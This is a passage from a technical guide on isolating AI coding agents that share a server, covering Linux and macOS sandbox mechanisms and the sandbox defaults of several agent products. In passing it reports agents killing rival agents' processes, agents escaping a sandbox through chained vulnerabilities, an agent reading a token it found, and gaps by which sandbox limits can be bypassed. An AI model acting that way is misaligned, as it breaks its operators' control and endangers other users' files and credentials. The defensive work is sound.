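Pinning would have prevented that, because a project whose lock file specified an earlier LiteLLM version would not have received the malicious one. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases younger than, for example, three days. This would have avoided both the LiteLLM attack and a similar one on the package telnyx, which lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes. Since April 2026 the JavaScript installer pnpm has waited 24 hours by default, according to the technical blogger Robert,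 whereas npm's equivalent is off by default. But a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, unless the project has a separate way to let them through.

Read-only tool directories protect the tools that agents share. If root owns the directories for global packages and common skills, an agent can't replace or add tools there. But it can still install a package in its own workspace and run it with full access to its account's files.

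A disposable environment is a container or virtual machine that is deleted after the task. Other agents never see its packages, and nothing installed in it survives. Malware can still steal any credential inside it while it exists, so it should contain only the credentials the task needs. Setting up the environment again each time is a burden. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an informal survey of 68 users of coding agents, in which fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox. Having to set up tools and logins from scratch was among the obstacles. An image with the common tools already installed removes much of this work.

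### Isn't this ordinary development work?

Developers install packages all day, and a coding agent that had to ask about each one would be nearly useless. That is a good objection to banning installation outright, but a much weaker one to restricting where agents install packages.

Package managers already make this distinction for human users, which is why npm installs into the project by default and Fedora's error message suggests a virtual environment. The same distinction suits agents. A could install any converter it likes in a disposable environment that contains `report.docx` and none of B's files. A can discard the converter if it is useless, and a malicious one can reach only that document and whatever credentials A was given. Installing the same converter in `/usr/local/bin/` or the shared skills folder changes what other people's agents run, so it makes sense to require those people's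 agreement.

A virtual environment keeps package versions apart but doesn't protect credentials by itself. The programs in it run under the agent's account, so they could read B's credentials as easily as A could. The malware in the FutureSearch incident arrived in a single Python environment and still collected secrets from the rest of the machine.

An installation can also spread beyond a disposable environment through the project itself. If A adds the converter to the project's dependency list and commits the change, everyone who later sets up the project will install it too. Reviewers should read changes to dependency lists and lock files as closely as code changes, even if the environment where A first tried the converter no longer exists.

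## How operating systems restrict which files an agent can reach

A disposable environment protects B's files by not containing them. An operating system can instead let both agents share one machine, or even one account, and deny A access to all but a few directories. The mechanisms differ in what they check and in whether their limits still apply when a command starts other programs.

### A directory restriction, stated formally

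A compact definition comes from Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*. They train coding agents by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, which involves running shell commands that a model has just written. Their sandbox has to guarantee two things about files:

```
writes(P) ⊆ W
reads(P)  ⊆ W ∪ R
```

The process that runs the agent's command, along with all its descendants, can write only within the task's working directory, including its subdirectories. These processes can read only there and in a fixed set of system paths, such as the directories that hold programs and libraries.

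In the converter example, W would be A's workspace, `/home/agents/a/work/`, and R might be `/usr` and a few other system directories. B's configuration file is outside both, so A could not read or change it.

The definition has to include descendants because a shell does most of its work by starting other programs, such as a Python interpreter or a compiler, which may start more programs. A limit on the shell alone wouldn't apply to any of them. But writes(P) doesn't include what other processes write on A's behalf. If A sends a request to a service that is already running, or adds a job to the system's scheduler, the process that changes the file is not A's descendant. A sandbox therefore also has to limit which other processes the agent can communicate with.

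Su and Wen also block network access and set a time limit. When the time runs out, a supervising process stops everything the command started. Background scripts like the two that Ash left running would not keep running after the command ends.

### Separate accounts with private directories

Giving each agent its own account is the oldest of these mechanisms. The kernel checks the permission bits whenever a process opens, creates, renames or deletes a file, and the agent's child processes inherit the account's user and group IDs.

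Running agents A and B under separate accounts keeps A out of B's directories if those directories have mode 0700, but it doesn't confine A to its workspace. A can still write anywhere in its own home directory and in shared temporary directories, and can read every file open to all accounts. Separate accounts therefore don't satisfy either line of the formal restriction.

An executable file can carry a set-user-ID bit, which makes the process that runs it take on the user ID of the file's owner instead of keeping the one it inherited. `sudo` belongs to root and works this way, so a child process can have far more access than its parent. Linux's `no_new_privs` setting turns this off for a process and all its descendants, and the Linux sandboxes described below rely on it.

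### Mount namespaces and bubblewrap

Linux arranges all its disks in a single directory tree. Mounting attaches a filesystem to the tree, and a bind mount makes an existing directory appear at a second location. A mount namespace is a list of mounts that belongs to a group of processes. According to the Linux manual page *mount_namespaces(7)*, processes in different mount namespaces have distinct directory trees. A path that leads to a file for one agent may therefore not exist for another.

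A small program called bubblewrap uses this to build sandboxes. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, it starts with an empty tree held in memory, and its options determine what to add. For agent A, the procedure would be:

1. bubblewrap creates a mount namespace with nothing in it.
2. It bind-mounts `/usr` and other system directories as read-only.
3. It bind-mounts `/home/agents/a/work/` as writable.
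4. It starts A's command, and all the command's children get the same tree.

When the last process exits, the tree in memory disappears, but changes in the workspace remain. bubblewrap also sets `no_new_privs`, so `sudo` can't raise A's privileges inside the sandbox.

The kernel enforces this restriction when it looks up a path. If A asks for B's configuration file, the lookup fails with "No such file or directory" rather than "Permission denied". The agent then has no refusal to work around, but it may try to create the file it believes is missing, as Opus 4.6 did with a repository that didn't exist. Here, the new file would at worst be created in the temporary tree and deleted with it.

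According to its documentation, bubblewrap is a tool for building sandboxes, and the arguments passed to it alone determine how much protection they provide. If someone bind-mounts all of `/home/agents/` as writable to fix a tool's missing-file error, agent A can edit agent B's configuration as easily as without the sandbox.

### Landlock's path rules

Landlock is a part of the Linux kernel that lets an ordinary process restrict itself, without administrator rights. The tree of directories stays as it is, and the kernel denies certain actions in parts of it. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, sets out the procedure:

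1. The program that launches the agent's command creates a ruleset and lists the kinds of action it covers, such as reading files, listing directories or deleting files. The kernel will deny every listed action unless a rule allows it. Almost all unlisted actions stay unrestricted.
2. The launcher adds rules. Each names a file or directory and the actions allowed there, including everything beneath it.
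3. It sets `no_new_privs`.
4. It applies the ruleset to itself, after which it can add restrictions but never remove any.
5. It starts the agent's command, which inherits the restrictions and passes them on to its own children.

Su and Wen's ruleset follows from their formal statement. For each path in R, one rule allows reading files, listing directories and running programs. One rule for W allows the same actions, plus writing, creating and removing files. No rule covers any other path, so the kernel denies these actions everywhere else.

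The kernel checks permission when a process opens a file and not at each later read or write, so files that were already open when the restriction began stay usable. A launcher should close any sensitive files, such as credentials, before it starts the agent.

Landlock can only take access away. A process can access a file only if the ordinary permission bits and every ruleset that applies to the process allow it. If a sandboxed agent starts a helper under a second ruleset, both rulesets apply to the helper, so it can't reach any file that the agent's ruleset blocks. Up to 16 rulesets can stack in this way.

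Within one ruleset, however, a single matching rule is enough to allow an action, which makes exceptions awkward. If a rule makes the whole workspace writable, no other rule in that ruleset can protect a configuration file inside it, though NVIDIA wants sandboxes to protect such files. The administrator has to move the file elsewhere or grant write access only to selected subdirectories. In bubblewrap, the administrator only has to mount that file as read-only on top of the writable workspace.

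### Where Landlock falls short of the formula

A Landlock ruleset doesn't quite confine a process's writes to the allowed set, writes(P) ⊆ W, because Landlock cannot yet restrict changes to a file's mode or owner. If agents A and B share an account, A owns B's files. Under Landlock, A can't rewrite B's converter, but it can still remove the permission to run it, which would break B's work just as effectively. Landlock also doesn't hide metadata, such as a file's size, from a process that already knows the path. Mounting B's files read-only prevents A from changing their mode, and leaving B's directory out of the file tree visible to A also prevents A from reading their metadata.

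Landlock treats emptying a file as a separate action from writing to it, and Salaün recommends always granting or withholding the two together. Su and Wen's published list of actions includes writing but not emptying. If their ruleset doesn't cover emptying, a process could empty any file outside W that the permission bits allow it to write to. If the ruleset covers emptying but no rule grants it, many programs would fail to overwrite their own files in W. Their code may well handle this correctly, but anyone who copies the specification should add the missing action.

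Landlock's protection also depends on the kernel version. It first appeared in Linux 5.13, and later versions added more controls, including the one over emptying files. Salaün advises programmers to use whatever the running kernel supports, and the sample code continues without a sandbox if Landlock is missing. That is reasonable for a document viewer, where the sandbox is an extra protection. But on shared machines, the same launcher may confine an agent on one server and leave it unconfined on another, with only a line in the output to show the difference.

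Newer versions of Landlock also limit contact with other processes, which matters when agents share an account. Landlock always prevents a sandboxed process from using the debugging interface to control a less restricted one. If the launcher enables these options, the kernel can also block signals to processes outside the sandbox, including the signal that stops a process, and connections to other programs' local sockets. Blocking signals would prevent A from shutting down B's processes, as agents did to their rivals in Anthropic's experiment with the Python backend.

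### What seccomp can filter

To open a file or start a program, a process has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Linux's seccomp feature runs a small filter program on each system call, and child processes inherit the filter. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the filter receives the call's number and arguments but can't follow pointers.

A system-call filter can block every attempt to open a file for writing, but it can't restrict access to a particular directory. When a process asks to open a file, the filter receives only the memory address where the path is stored, so it can't tell which directory the file is in.

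The filter is designed not to read the file name from memory, because another thread of the same process could replace the name after the check and before the kernel used it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race, and it has undermined many tools that inspect system calls.

The documentation states that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox". Filtering is useful alongside one because it can block calls that an agent's commands don't need, such as those for loading code into the kernel. Blocking calls also leaves fewer places where a flaw in the kernel could be exploited.

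### Fixed rules and a supervisor in Sandlock

Some restrictions depend on facts that don't exist until a command is running. For example, installing a project's packages requires the network but running its tests usually doesn't, and one command may do both. Seccomp has a second mode for such cases, in which the kernel pauses a system call and lets another process decide how to handle it. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines this mode with Landlock in a sandbox for commands that agents run, and the sandbox needs no administrator rights.

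Sandlock enforces each rule at the earliest point where the decision can be made reliably. If that decision can be made before the command starts, Sandlock puts the rule in the kernel. Otherwise a supervisor, an ordinary program outside the sandbox, decides while the command runs.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which directories the command can read or write | Kernel, through Landlock |
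| Which TCP ports it can use, if the rule names only ports | Kernel, through Landlock |
| Which system calls are always forbidden | Kernel, through seccomp |
| Whether it can connect to a particular host or web address | Supervisor |
| How many processes it can start and how much memory it can request | Supervisor |
| What happens when it starts another program | Supervisor, which can consult the harness |
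| Whether its changes to files become permanent | Supervisor captures them, and the policy or a person decides |

To run a command, Sandlock creates a child process, which applies the Landlock rules and then the seccomp filter. The child waits until the supervisor is ready, so no part of the agent's command runs unsupervised. From then on, most system calls go straight to the kernel. For the rest, the supervisor can allow the call, deny it, or carry it out itself and return the result.

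The supervisor makes network connections itself because of the same race that limits seccomp filters. If it checked an address and then told the kernel to proceed, the kernel would read the address from the command's memory again, and it might have changed. The supervisor therefore copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to connect. When it must inspect a new program's arguments, it freezes every process that could alter them, and denies the call if it can't. The supervisor never checks permissions for file paths, because Landlock has already done so.

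The supervisor does intercept file operations for another purpose, so that it can redirect a command's writes to a separate directory. When the command reads, the supervisor merges that directory with the original files, so the command sees its own changes while the originals stay untouched. Afterwards, someone can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. If A and B had to share a project directory, B's colleague could use this to look at A's edits before B's harness loaded them.

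A harness can also give Sandlock a function to call at certain events. The function can tighten the restrictions on a running command without restarting it. For example, it can cut off the network for the rest of the run when the test runner starts.

Wang and Zheng compare Sandlock with Docker, Firecracker, gVisor and bubblewrap, and list such a function only for Sandlock. They developed Sandlock and chose the criteria, and they acknowledge elsewhere that Docker can also forward selected system calls to another program. The design is persuasive mainly because the file restrictions, which matter most to B, don't depend on the supervisor deciding correctly. The supervisor is still one more program that has to work correctly, and Wang and Zheng's threat model assumes that it does.

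### Seatbelt profiles on macOS

macOS has neither Landlock nor mount namespaces. Its counterpart is Seatbelt, which enforces a profile, a text that lists operations to allow or deny and can limit each rule to certain paths. A command named `sandbox-exec` starts a program under a given profile. The kernel then checks the program's operations against the profile, and child processes inherit it.

A profile can express the formal restriction quite directly. It denies everything by default, then allows reading in W and R and writing in W. Unlike a Landlock ruleset, it can also exclude a single file or folder from a writable directory. This may be one reason Codex made its `.codex` folder read-only on macOS first.

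Prasakis lists several open-source agent sandboxes that depend on Seatbelt, including nono and Agent Safehouse. These tools rely on the `sandbox-exec` command, which Apple has marked as deprecated.

### Containers, microVMs and the shared kernel

A container combines several of the Linux mechanisms. It gives a group of processes its own namespaces, a seccomp filter, limits on memory and processor time, and an image that holds the programs and libraries they need. The processes can open files in the image and in any mounted host directories. A container that holds only `report.docx` and a converter is a good sandbox for A. If all of `/home/agents/` is mounted, the container does not protect any of B's files.

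A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own small kernel. When a process inside opens a file, that kernel handles the call and looks for the file on a virtual disk. The host's files are absent unless someone copies them in or shares a directory. Prasakis assumes that an agent in a microVM has full administrator rights there. An agent that needs to install system packages can use `sudo` freely inside the microVM, and the host's files are at risk only in shared directories.

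| Mechanism | What decides access to a file | When | What child processes inherit | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | User and group IDs against permission bits | On opening, creating, renaming or deleting | The IDs, except through set-user-ID programs | Host's |
| Mount namespace | Whether the path exists in the process's tree, and whether its mount is read-only | On looking up or changing a path | The same tree | Host's |
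| Landlock | Rules for directories and the files beneath them | On opening, creating, renaming or deleting | All rulesets, permanently | Host's |
| seccomp | Call number and plain arguments, not the path | At each system call | The filter, permanently | Host's |
| Seatbelt | The profile's rules on operations and paths | At each operation it covers | The profile | Host's |
| Container | The image, the mounted directories and the permission bits | As for mount namespaces and accounts | Membership of the container | Host's |
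| MicroVM | The guest's own permissions, and what the host shares | In the guest's kernel, then at the virtual disk or shared directory | Everything started inside stays inside | Its own |

Every mechanism except the microVM relies on the host's kernel to enforce the limits, and the restricted processes make system calls to that same kernel. A serious kernel flaw could therefore let an attacker bypass an account boundary, a Landlock ruleset and a container together and reach every file on the machine. An attacker inside a microVM would have to break out through the virtual machine monitor, the host program that runs the guest. gVisor provides intermediate isolation because it handles a container's system calls in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program.

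Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs for this reason but leaves the comparison with Seatbelt open, since it depends on the kind of attack expected. Wang and Zheng say that Sandlock does not defend against kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM when the machine's users may attack one another.

The shared kernel hardly matters for a careless edit like A's change of paper size, because A isn't trying to exploit anything. It matters more for malicious packages and for agents that can find vulnerabilities themselves. Prasakis cites OpenAI's agents that got out of their sandbox through a chain of vulnerabilities and broke into Hugging Face. A separate kernel doesn't fully protect against such escapes, since those agents got out through the network controls, which a microVM needs as much as a container does.

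### The two agents under four arrangements

In the first, third and fourth arrangements of the converter example, both agents use the account `agents`, whose home directory is `/home/agents/`. In the second, each has its own account and home directory, and B's files keep their modes of 0700, 0600 and 0500. Nobody has `sudo` yet. The write restriction is a Landlock ruleset that covers only writing, with W set to `/home/agents/a/work/`. The last arrangement adds a read restriction, with R set to system directories.

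| Agent A tries to | Shared account, no sandbox | Separate accounts | Shared account, write restriction | Shared account, read and write restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List B's directory | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Read B's configuration | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Overwrite B's tool | Yes, after resetting its mode | No | No | No |
| Install into the home directory | Yes, and B may load it | Yes, but only into A's own | No | No |
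| Write in A's workspace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without a sandbox, A has the owner's rights throughout the account, including over any shared folder from which B loads skills.

When A and B have separate accounts, the permission modes on B's files apply to A and keep it out of B's directory. A can still install anything in its own home directory, but B won't load it.

The write restriction lets A put files only in its workspace, W. A therefore can't write to its own tool directory, `/home/agents/a/tools/`, which is outside W. If A needs its own converter, it has to install one in W, where B never looks.

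The last arrangement blocks everything but the workspace, so A again has no converter. The administrator can solve this by adding B's converter and any libraries it needs to R, which may contain single files as well as directories. A can then run the converter but can't change it. B's settings file stays hidden, and the converter still works because B's harness, not the converter, reads that file.

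### Adding sudo or a shared directory

With separate accounts, unrestricted `sudo` changes every "No" in the table to "Yes". It has no effect in the two restricted arrangements, because `no_new_privs` prevents `sudo` from gaining root privileges. This also prevents A from installing system packages from inside the sandbox.

An administrator could start the sandbox as root and leave `no_new_privs` off, so that `sudo` works again. Landlock's path rules would still apply to commands run with `sudo`. But Salaün advises against leaving `no_new_privs` off unless it is intentional, because a privileged program may behave unexpectedly under limits it wasn't written for, and an agent could exploit that.

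The opposite happens in a group-writable directory. Suppose both accounts belong to a group that can write to `/srv/project/`, which contains B's configuration file. With separate accounts alone, A can list the directory and replace the file, whatever the file's mode. Under a write restriction, A can't replace it unless `/srv/project/` is also in W. If the agents need to work there together, the directory has to be in W and Landlock no longer protects the file, so B's configuration should be kept somewhere else.

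### Searching under a write restriction

Restricting an agent's writes does not limit what it can read. If a Landlock ruleset covers only write actions, the kernel checks reads only against the file permission bits. When two agents share a user account, those bits let each agent read all of the other's files. One agent could search the whole home directory for a file converter, copy the other agent's converter into its own workspace and run it there. It could also find the other agent's credentials during the search.

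What A reads also goes to the model provider. If the sandbox allows network access, A can use a credential it finds to log in as B.

People leave reads unrestricted because restricting them takes more work. Programs load libraries, certificates and settings from all over the system, and some stop with an obscure error if they can't read one. The set of readable files has to be large enough for programs to run but must not include other agents' directories. The simplest workaround is to allow reading the entire home directory, but this removes most of the protection when agents share an account. Separate accounts avoid much of this work, since each account can normally read system files but not another account's private files.

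### Checking the command or checking the file

Some harnesses try to restrict file access by examining the text of a command before running it. They may allow only listed programs, or reject a command that mentions a path outside the workspace. Suppose A runs `make pdf`. The command looks harmless and names no file, but `make` follows instructions in a project file, which may start a script, which may open B's configuration. To catch this, the harness would have to work out in advance everything that `make` will do. The kernel can check each access as it happens, because the script has to make a system call to open the file, however the command was worded. For this reason, Su and Wen's sandbox enforces its limits in the kernel and doesn't rely on a list of permitted shell commands.

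Program names are unreliable too. Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill can change the `PATH` list or overwrite a helper script, so that a trusted name starts a different program. They also found that all four agents they examined check file access at the same privilege level as they process input. Code that takes over such an agent can disable the check, but an agent can't alter the kernel's rules from inside a working sandbox. Wang and Zheng's product, Sandlock, can inspect the arguments of each new program, but they call that a signal and "not a containment boundary", because hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or do the same job without it.

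Checks on a command's text can still catch mistakes that a directory restriction permits. Deleting everything in the workspace is a write within W, so the kernel allows it. Su and Wen therefore also reject commands that match patterns for recursive deletion or for programs that endlessly start copies of themselves. A harness can also explain why it refused a command and ask the user what to do, while the kernel returns only an error code.

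## What agent products restrict by default, according to their documentation

Mechanisms such as bubblewrap and Seatbelt protect agent B's files only if agent A's harness turns them on and gives them the right directories. Few people write sandbox rules by hand, so which files A can reach usually depends on the defaults of the product it runs in. Those defaults change often, so the table gives a date for the documentation behind each row.

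| Product | Sandbox on by default? | Where the agent can write | Where it can read | Protection for configuration files | What happens after a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 2026 | No | With the sandbox on, commands can write in the working directory, a temporary directory and added directories | Almost the whole machine | Its own files, Git hooks and some editor settings | The model can request a rerun outside the sandbox |
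| Codex, June to September 2026 | Yes | Workspace and temporary directories | Almost the whole machine | `.codex`, `.agents` and `.git` in the workspace | Codex asks the user for approval |
| Cursor, November 2026 | Yes, for shell commands in the recommended mode | Workspace and temporary directories | Almost the whole machine | JSON files in `.cursor` and `.claude`, Git hooks, VS Code settings | The agent can rerun the command outside the sandbox if a second model allows it |
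| OpenClaw, 2026 | No | Wherever its account can | Wherever its account can | Only against changes through its own tools | Nothing to block commands by default |
| Docker's agent, November 2026 | No limits on its file tools | Wherever its process can | Wherever its process can | None by default | With limits set, the file tool returns an error |

All five products let an agent read far outside its workspace by default. If A and B share an account, none of these defaults would stop one of A's commands from reading `/home/agents/b/credentials.json`.

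### Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw

Codex starts its sandbox automatically. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, in June 2026 the commands Codex ran had no network access unless the user enabled it. Codex asks the user for approval when a task needs to go beyond the sandbox, though the user can leave these decisions to a reviewing model. In a folder without version control, Codex recommends a read-only mode, presumably because edits there are harder to undo. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese-language page from September, recommends starting with workspace access and approval requests.

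In a post about building the sandbox for Windows, OpenAI explains that the default mode lets Codex "read files almost anywhere". It is less clear how well users can restrict this access. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, warned that as of April 2026 the agent could read almost anything on the computer, whatever the configuration. OpenAI's *Permissions*, from June, describes a beta feature with rules that deny reading. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by then, but Codex ignores the new rules if an older sandbox setting remains in any active configuration file, so even a correctly written rule can have no effect. It is worth testing a rule by asking Codex to read a harmless file that the rule should hide.

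Cursor's recommended mode since May 2026, called Auto-review, runs shell commands in a sandbox when they can work within its limits. A classifier, a second model that judges whether an action is safe, reviews the commands that can't. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, Cursor added a setting on 1 October 2026 that makes the agent ask before reading files outside the workspace. The user who complained on Cursor's forum a year earlier wanted much the same thing. The setting is off by default, and a project's own file can override the user's choice unless an administrator has locked the setting for the team.

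Cursor is unusual in protecting a competitor's settings. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, sandboxed commands can't change JSON files in Claude Code's `.claude` folder. They can still change Markdown files there and write to Cursor's own folders for rules, skills and agents. One Cursor agent could therefore rewrite instructions that another loads from the same project.

The products also differ in how easily a sandboxed agent can install software. Cursor's default list of allowed network addresses includes the npm and PyPI registries, so a sandboxed command can download a package without approval. Claude Code's list starts empty, and the user or, in one mode, a classifier must approve each new address.

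OpenClaw leaves the sandbox to the operator, so by default only its account's permissions limit what its shell commands can reach.

### Claude Code's boundary

A user turns on Claude Code's sandbox with the `/sandbox` command or a line in a settings file. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, which comes with the system. On Linux and WSL2, the Linux subsystem on Windows, the user has to install bubblewrap and socat, which relays network traffic. The sandbox doesn't work on Windows itself.

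According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, a sandboxed shell command and every process it starts can write in the working directory, the user's temporary directory, and any directories the user has added to the session. They can read nearly everything else on the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Anthropic supplies no list of credentials to hide, so a user who wants to hide them has to name each file or directory.

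If someone starts A in Claude Code from `/home/agents/a/work/` with the sandbox on, A's shell commands can read B's configuration file but can't change it. If the person starts Claude Code from `/home/agents/` instead, all of B's files are in the working directory and A can change most of them. The temporary directory is also a risk on a shared account. It belongs to the user, not the session, so two agents under one account presumably share it.

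Even in the writable directories, the sandbox blocks writes to Claude Code's settings, skills, hooks and list of MCP servers. It also protects Git hooks, shell start-up files and the settings of some code editors. B's `config.json` matches none of these names, so the sandbox doesn't protect it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* mentioned only settings files as protected, so either the protection or its documentation has since expanded.

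### Settings that widen or narrow it

| Setting | Effect on shell commands |
|---|---|
| `allowWrite` | Opens more directories for writing |
| `denyWrite` | Blocks writing to a path inside a writable directory |
| `denyRead` and `allowRead` | Hide a directory, and reopen part of it |
| `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` | Hides the home directory and other places with users' files, with some exceptions |
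| `credentials` | Hides named credentials, or on Linux can give commands a placeholder instead |
| `excludedCommands` | Runs matching commands without the sandbox |
| `filesystem.disabled` | Removes all file limits but keeps the network limits |
| `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, set to false | Stops the model from rerunning blocked commands outside the sandbox |
| `failIfUnavailable`, set to true | Makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start |

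The most useful addition for A is a `denyRead` rule for the home directory and an `allowRead` rule for A's workspace. When read rules overlap, the one with the narrower path applies, so A's commands can read A's project but none of B's files. A program that needs settings from the home directory will then fail until someone allows those files too.

The placeholder option helps when a command has to log in somewhere. The command receives a meaningless string instead of the real token, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the token into requests to approved addresses. The command can then use the token without being able to read or copy it. This would have kept Opus 4.6 from reading the access token it found, if the token had been on the list.

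`excludedCommands` is easy to set too broadly. The Docker CLI doesn't work inside the sandbox, so users often need to exclude at least some Docker commands from it. Anthropic warns that an excluded tool may read its instructions from a workspace file, which Claude can edit before running the tool with the user's full access. If a tool only needs to write to one more directory, `allowWrite` is much safer.

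Several settings files can apply to one session, and Claude Code normally combines their lists, so a project's file can allow access to directories that the user never mentioned. It can't turn off file isolation altogether, because Claude Code ignores `filesystem.disabled` in project files.

### Blocked commands and permission prompts

When the sandbox blocks a command, the model receives the error and can request a rerun outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, the user is prompted to approve the rerun. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow it. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the command runs without either check.

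If a user allows every `curl` command, which transfers data over the network, to avoid repeated prompts, Claude Code can also rerun `curl` outside the sandbox without asking. Users can require a prompt for every such rerun or turn off such reruns entirely.

File protections sometimes block ordinary work. For example, if a colleague updates a skill stored in the team's repository, Claude's `git merge` can fail because it has to replace a protected file in `.claude/skills`. Claude may then offer to repeat the merge outside the sandbox. The user has to decide whether the incoming skill is safe, without any help from the error message.

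Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the post that introduced the sandbox on 20 October 2025, reports that sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%" in internal use. Anthropic doesn't say how many users, what period or what kinds of task the figure covers, or how it made the comparison.

The 84% figure measures interruptions, and it depends on how Claude Code handles approvals. In auto-allow mode, Claude Code approves most commands without a prompt because they run in the sandbox. In regular permissions mode, the sandbox enforces the same limits, but the usual prompts remain. The figure therefore can't show how much harm the sandbox prevents. Anthropic doesn't support the word "safely" with a count of harmful actions before and after sandboxing.

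Anthropic argues that fewer permission prompts may make people safer if they read the remaining ones more carefully, but its post includes no measurements of this effect.

The same post says a compromised Claude Code can't steal users' SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines. But sandboxed commands can read those keys by default, so the claim depends mainly on the network limits, which are meant to stop a command from sending the keys to an unapproved address.

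### Sandboxing commands or the whole process

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the processes that run shell commands. The harness runs outside it because it needs access that the commands shouldn't have, such as the login for the model provider and permission to update its own settings.

The sandbox therefore also doesn't cover anything the harness does directly. When Claude uses its built-in Edit tool, the harness opens and changes the file in its own process, without starting a shell. The harness also starts local MCP servers and hooks as separate processes with the user's full access. A could use an MCP server that can write files to change B's configuration, even though A's own shell commands can't.

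Claude Code checks its file tools against permission rules, not `denyRead` entries. A `denyRead` entry hides B's directory from A's shell commands, but the Read tool can still open files there if the permission rules allow it. A permission rule that denies reading blocks both, because Claude Code also applies permission rules when it builds the sandbox.

Sandbox coverage differs in other products. The Codex sandbox covers both built-in file operations and the commands Codex starts, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox* from June 2026. Cursor's sandbox applies only to shell commands, but its new reading limit covers both sandboxed commands and the agent's file tools.

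A user can restrict all of Claude Code by running the harness inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program that applies bubblewrap or Seatbelt to any process. File tools, hooks and local MCP servers then inherit the same limits as shell commands. In November 2026, Anthropic considered the built-in sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended runs and recommended one of these outer boundaries whenever Claude Code runs without permission prompts.

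| Action by agent A | Built-in sandbox | Whole process in the runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command edits B's file | Blocked | Blocked |
| Edit tool changes B's file | Depends on permission rules | Blocked |
| Hook changes B's file | Allowed | Blocked |
| Local MCP server changes B's file | Allowed | Blocked |

The table assumes that A and B share an account and that B's file is outside every directory A can write to. Setting up the runtime that way takes some care because Claude Code has to write to `~/.claude`, and B loads its settings from the same folder if it runs in Claude Code. The runtime protects some configuration files automatically, but Anthropic tells users to deny writes to the others, since an agent could otherwise add a hook that later runs without a sandbox.

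On macOS, the runtime checks protected names at each write, so it covers a repository that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, it builds its list at launch and misses anything the agent creates later. Anthropic advises Linux users to review new files after an unattended run.

A virtual machine avoids some of these problems by keeping files out of the agent's reach. Docker Sandboxes run an agent in a microVM, where it can see the project's configuration but not the user's own configuration folder, which stays on the host. Cursor runs there without approval prompts by default, so the choice of shared directories is especially important.

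### When the sandbox cannot start

At the start of June 2026, Anthropic's documentation said that if Claude Code's sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code would show a warning and run commands unsandboxed. Running commands unsandboxed was still the default on 21 October, but the documentation no longer mentioned a warning when the sandbox fails to start, though the `/sandbox` panel still listed missing software. To make Claude Code exit instead, a user has to set `failIfUnavailable` to true.

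As with Landlock, copying one settings file to several servers can leave them unevenly protected, because a server without bubblewrap runs every command with the full access of the agent's account.

On a shared server, `failIfUnavailable` is the right choice, even if some agents stop until someone repairs the installation. The person who benefits from running an agent unsandboxed may not be the one whose files are at risk. A developer alone on a laptop might reasonably prefer an unsandboxed agent to one that stops working after a system update.

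Bubblewrap may not work even when it is installed. Ubuntu 24.04 and later restrict a kernel feature that it needs, so an administrator may have to add a security profile. Inside some containers, bubblewrap has to run in a weaker mode, which Anthropic recommends only if the container already provides the isolation.

If Codex finds no installed copy of bubblewrap, it uses a bundled one. It warns at startup if bubblewrap is missing or the bundled copy can't create the isolation it needs. OpenAI's *Sandbox* doesn't specify whether commands then fail or run unprotected. For containers that can't support Codex's sandbox, OpenAI recommends securing the container and turning off the sandbox inside it.

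Anthropic's runtime is stricter than the company's built-in sandbox. It does not start if its settings file is invalid. If there is no settings file, it starts with almost no write access and no network access, so Anthropic warns users that a clean start does not prove their settings loaded.

Testing the sandbox directly is more reliable than reading the settings. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create a file called `sandbox-probe` in the home directory, which should fail if that directory isn't writable. The request has to go through the model because commands typed into Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

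### Docker's empty list

Docker's agent has built-in tools for reading and writing files, and an administrator can restrict them with a list of allowed directories and a list of denied ones. According to Docker's *Filesystem Tool*, as of November 2026 both lists are empty by default, and an empty allowlist means unrestricted access.

If an administrator gives A the file tools without filling in either list, A can open B's configuration file by its full path and change it if the account's file permissions allow. If the allowlist contains only `"."`, the working directory, the tool rejects the same request before accessing the disk. It returns an error that the model can read, so A can try another approach or report the problem.

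If the table of file rules in a Codex permission profile is empty, Codex keeps access restricted and shows a warning at startup, whereas Docker's default is permissive. A Codex user who forgets to finish the configuration will probably notice within minutes, because the agent can't do its job. With Docker's default, the agent still works, so users have no reason to check its file access.

Docker's sample configuration would also be unsafe for the two agents in the converter example. It allows access to the working directory and the whole home directory, except the folders for SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials. That is a sensible compromise for one person's laptop, but in the agents' shared account the home directory contains all of B's files, so A could access B's tools, configuration and other credentials.

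These lists apply only to Docker's file tools, which check where a link leads before they allow access. Shell commands need a separate restriction.

### A policy for two agents on one server

None of the defaults adequately protects A and B from each other on a shared account. The following policy would, and an administrator could enforce most of it with any of the five products.

1. Agent A runs under the account `agent-a` and agent B under `agent-b`. Neither account has `sudo`, and other accounts can't enter their home directories.
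2. Each agent can write in its own workspace and its own temporary directory. Its harness can also save session records in its home directory, but can't change its own permission settings.
3. Each agent has an outgoing folder that the other can read but not change. Nobody keeps settings, skills or hooks there.
4. Each agent's workspace and home directory are hidden from the other agent, as are people's private files. An agent gets only the credentials that its tasks need.
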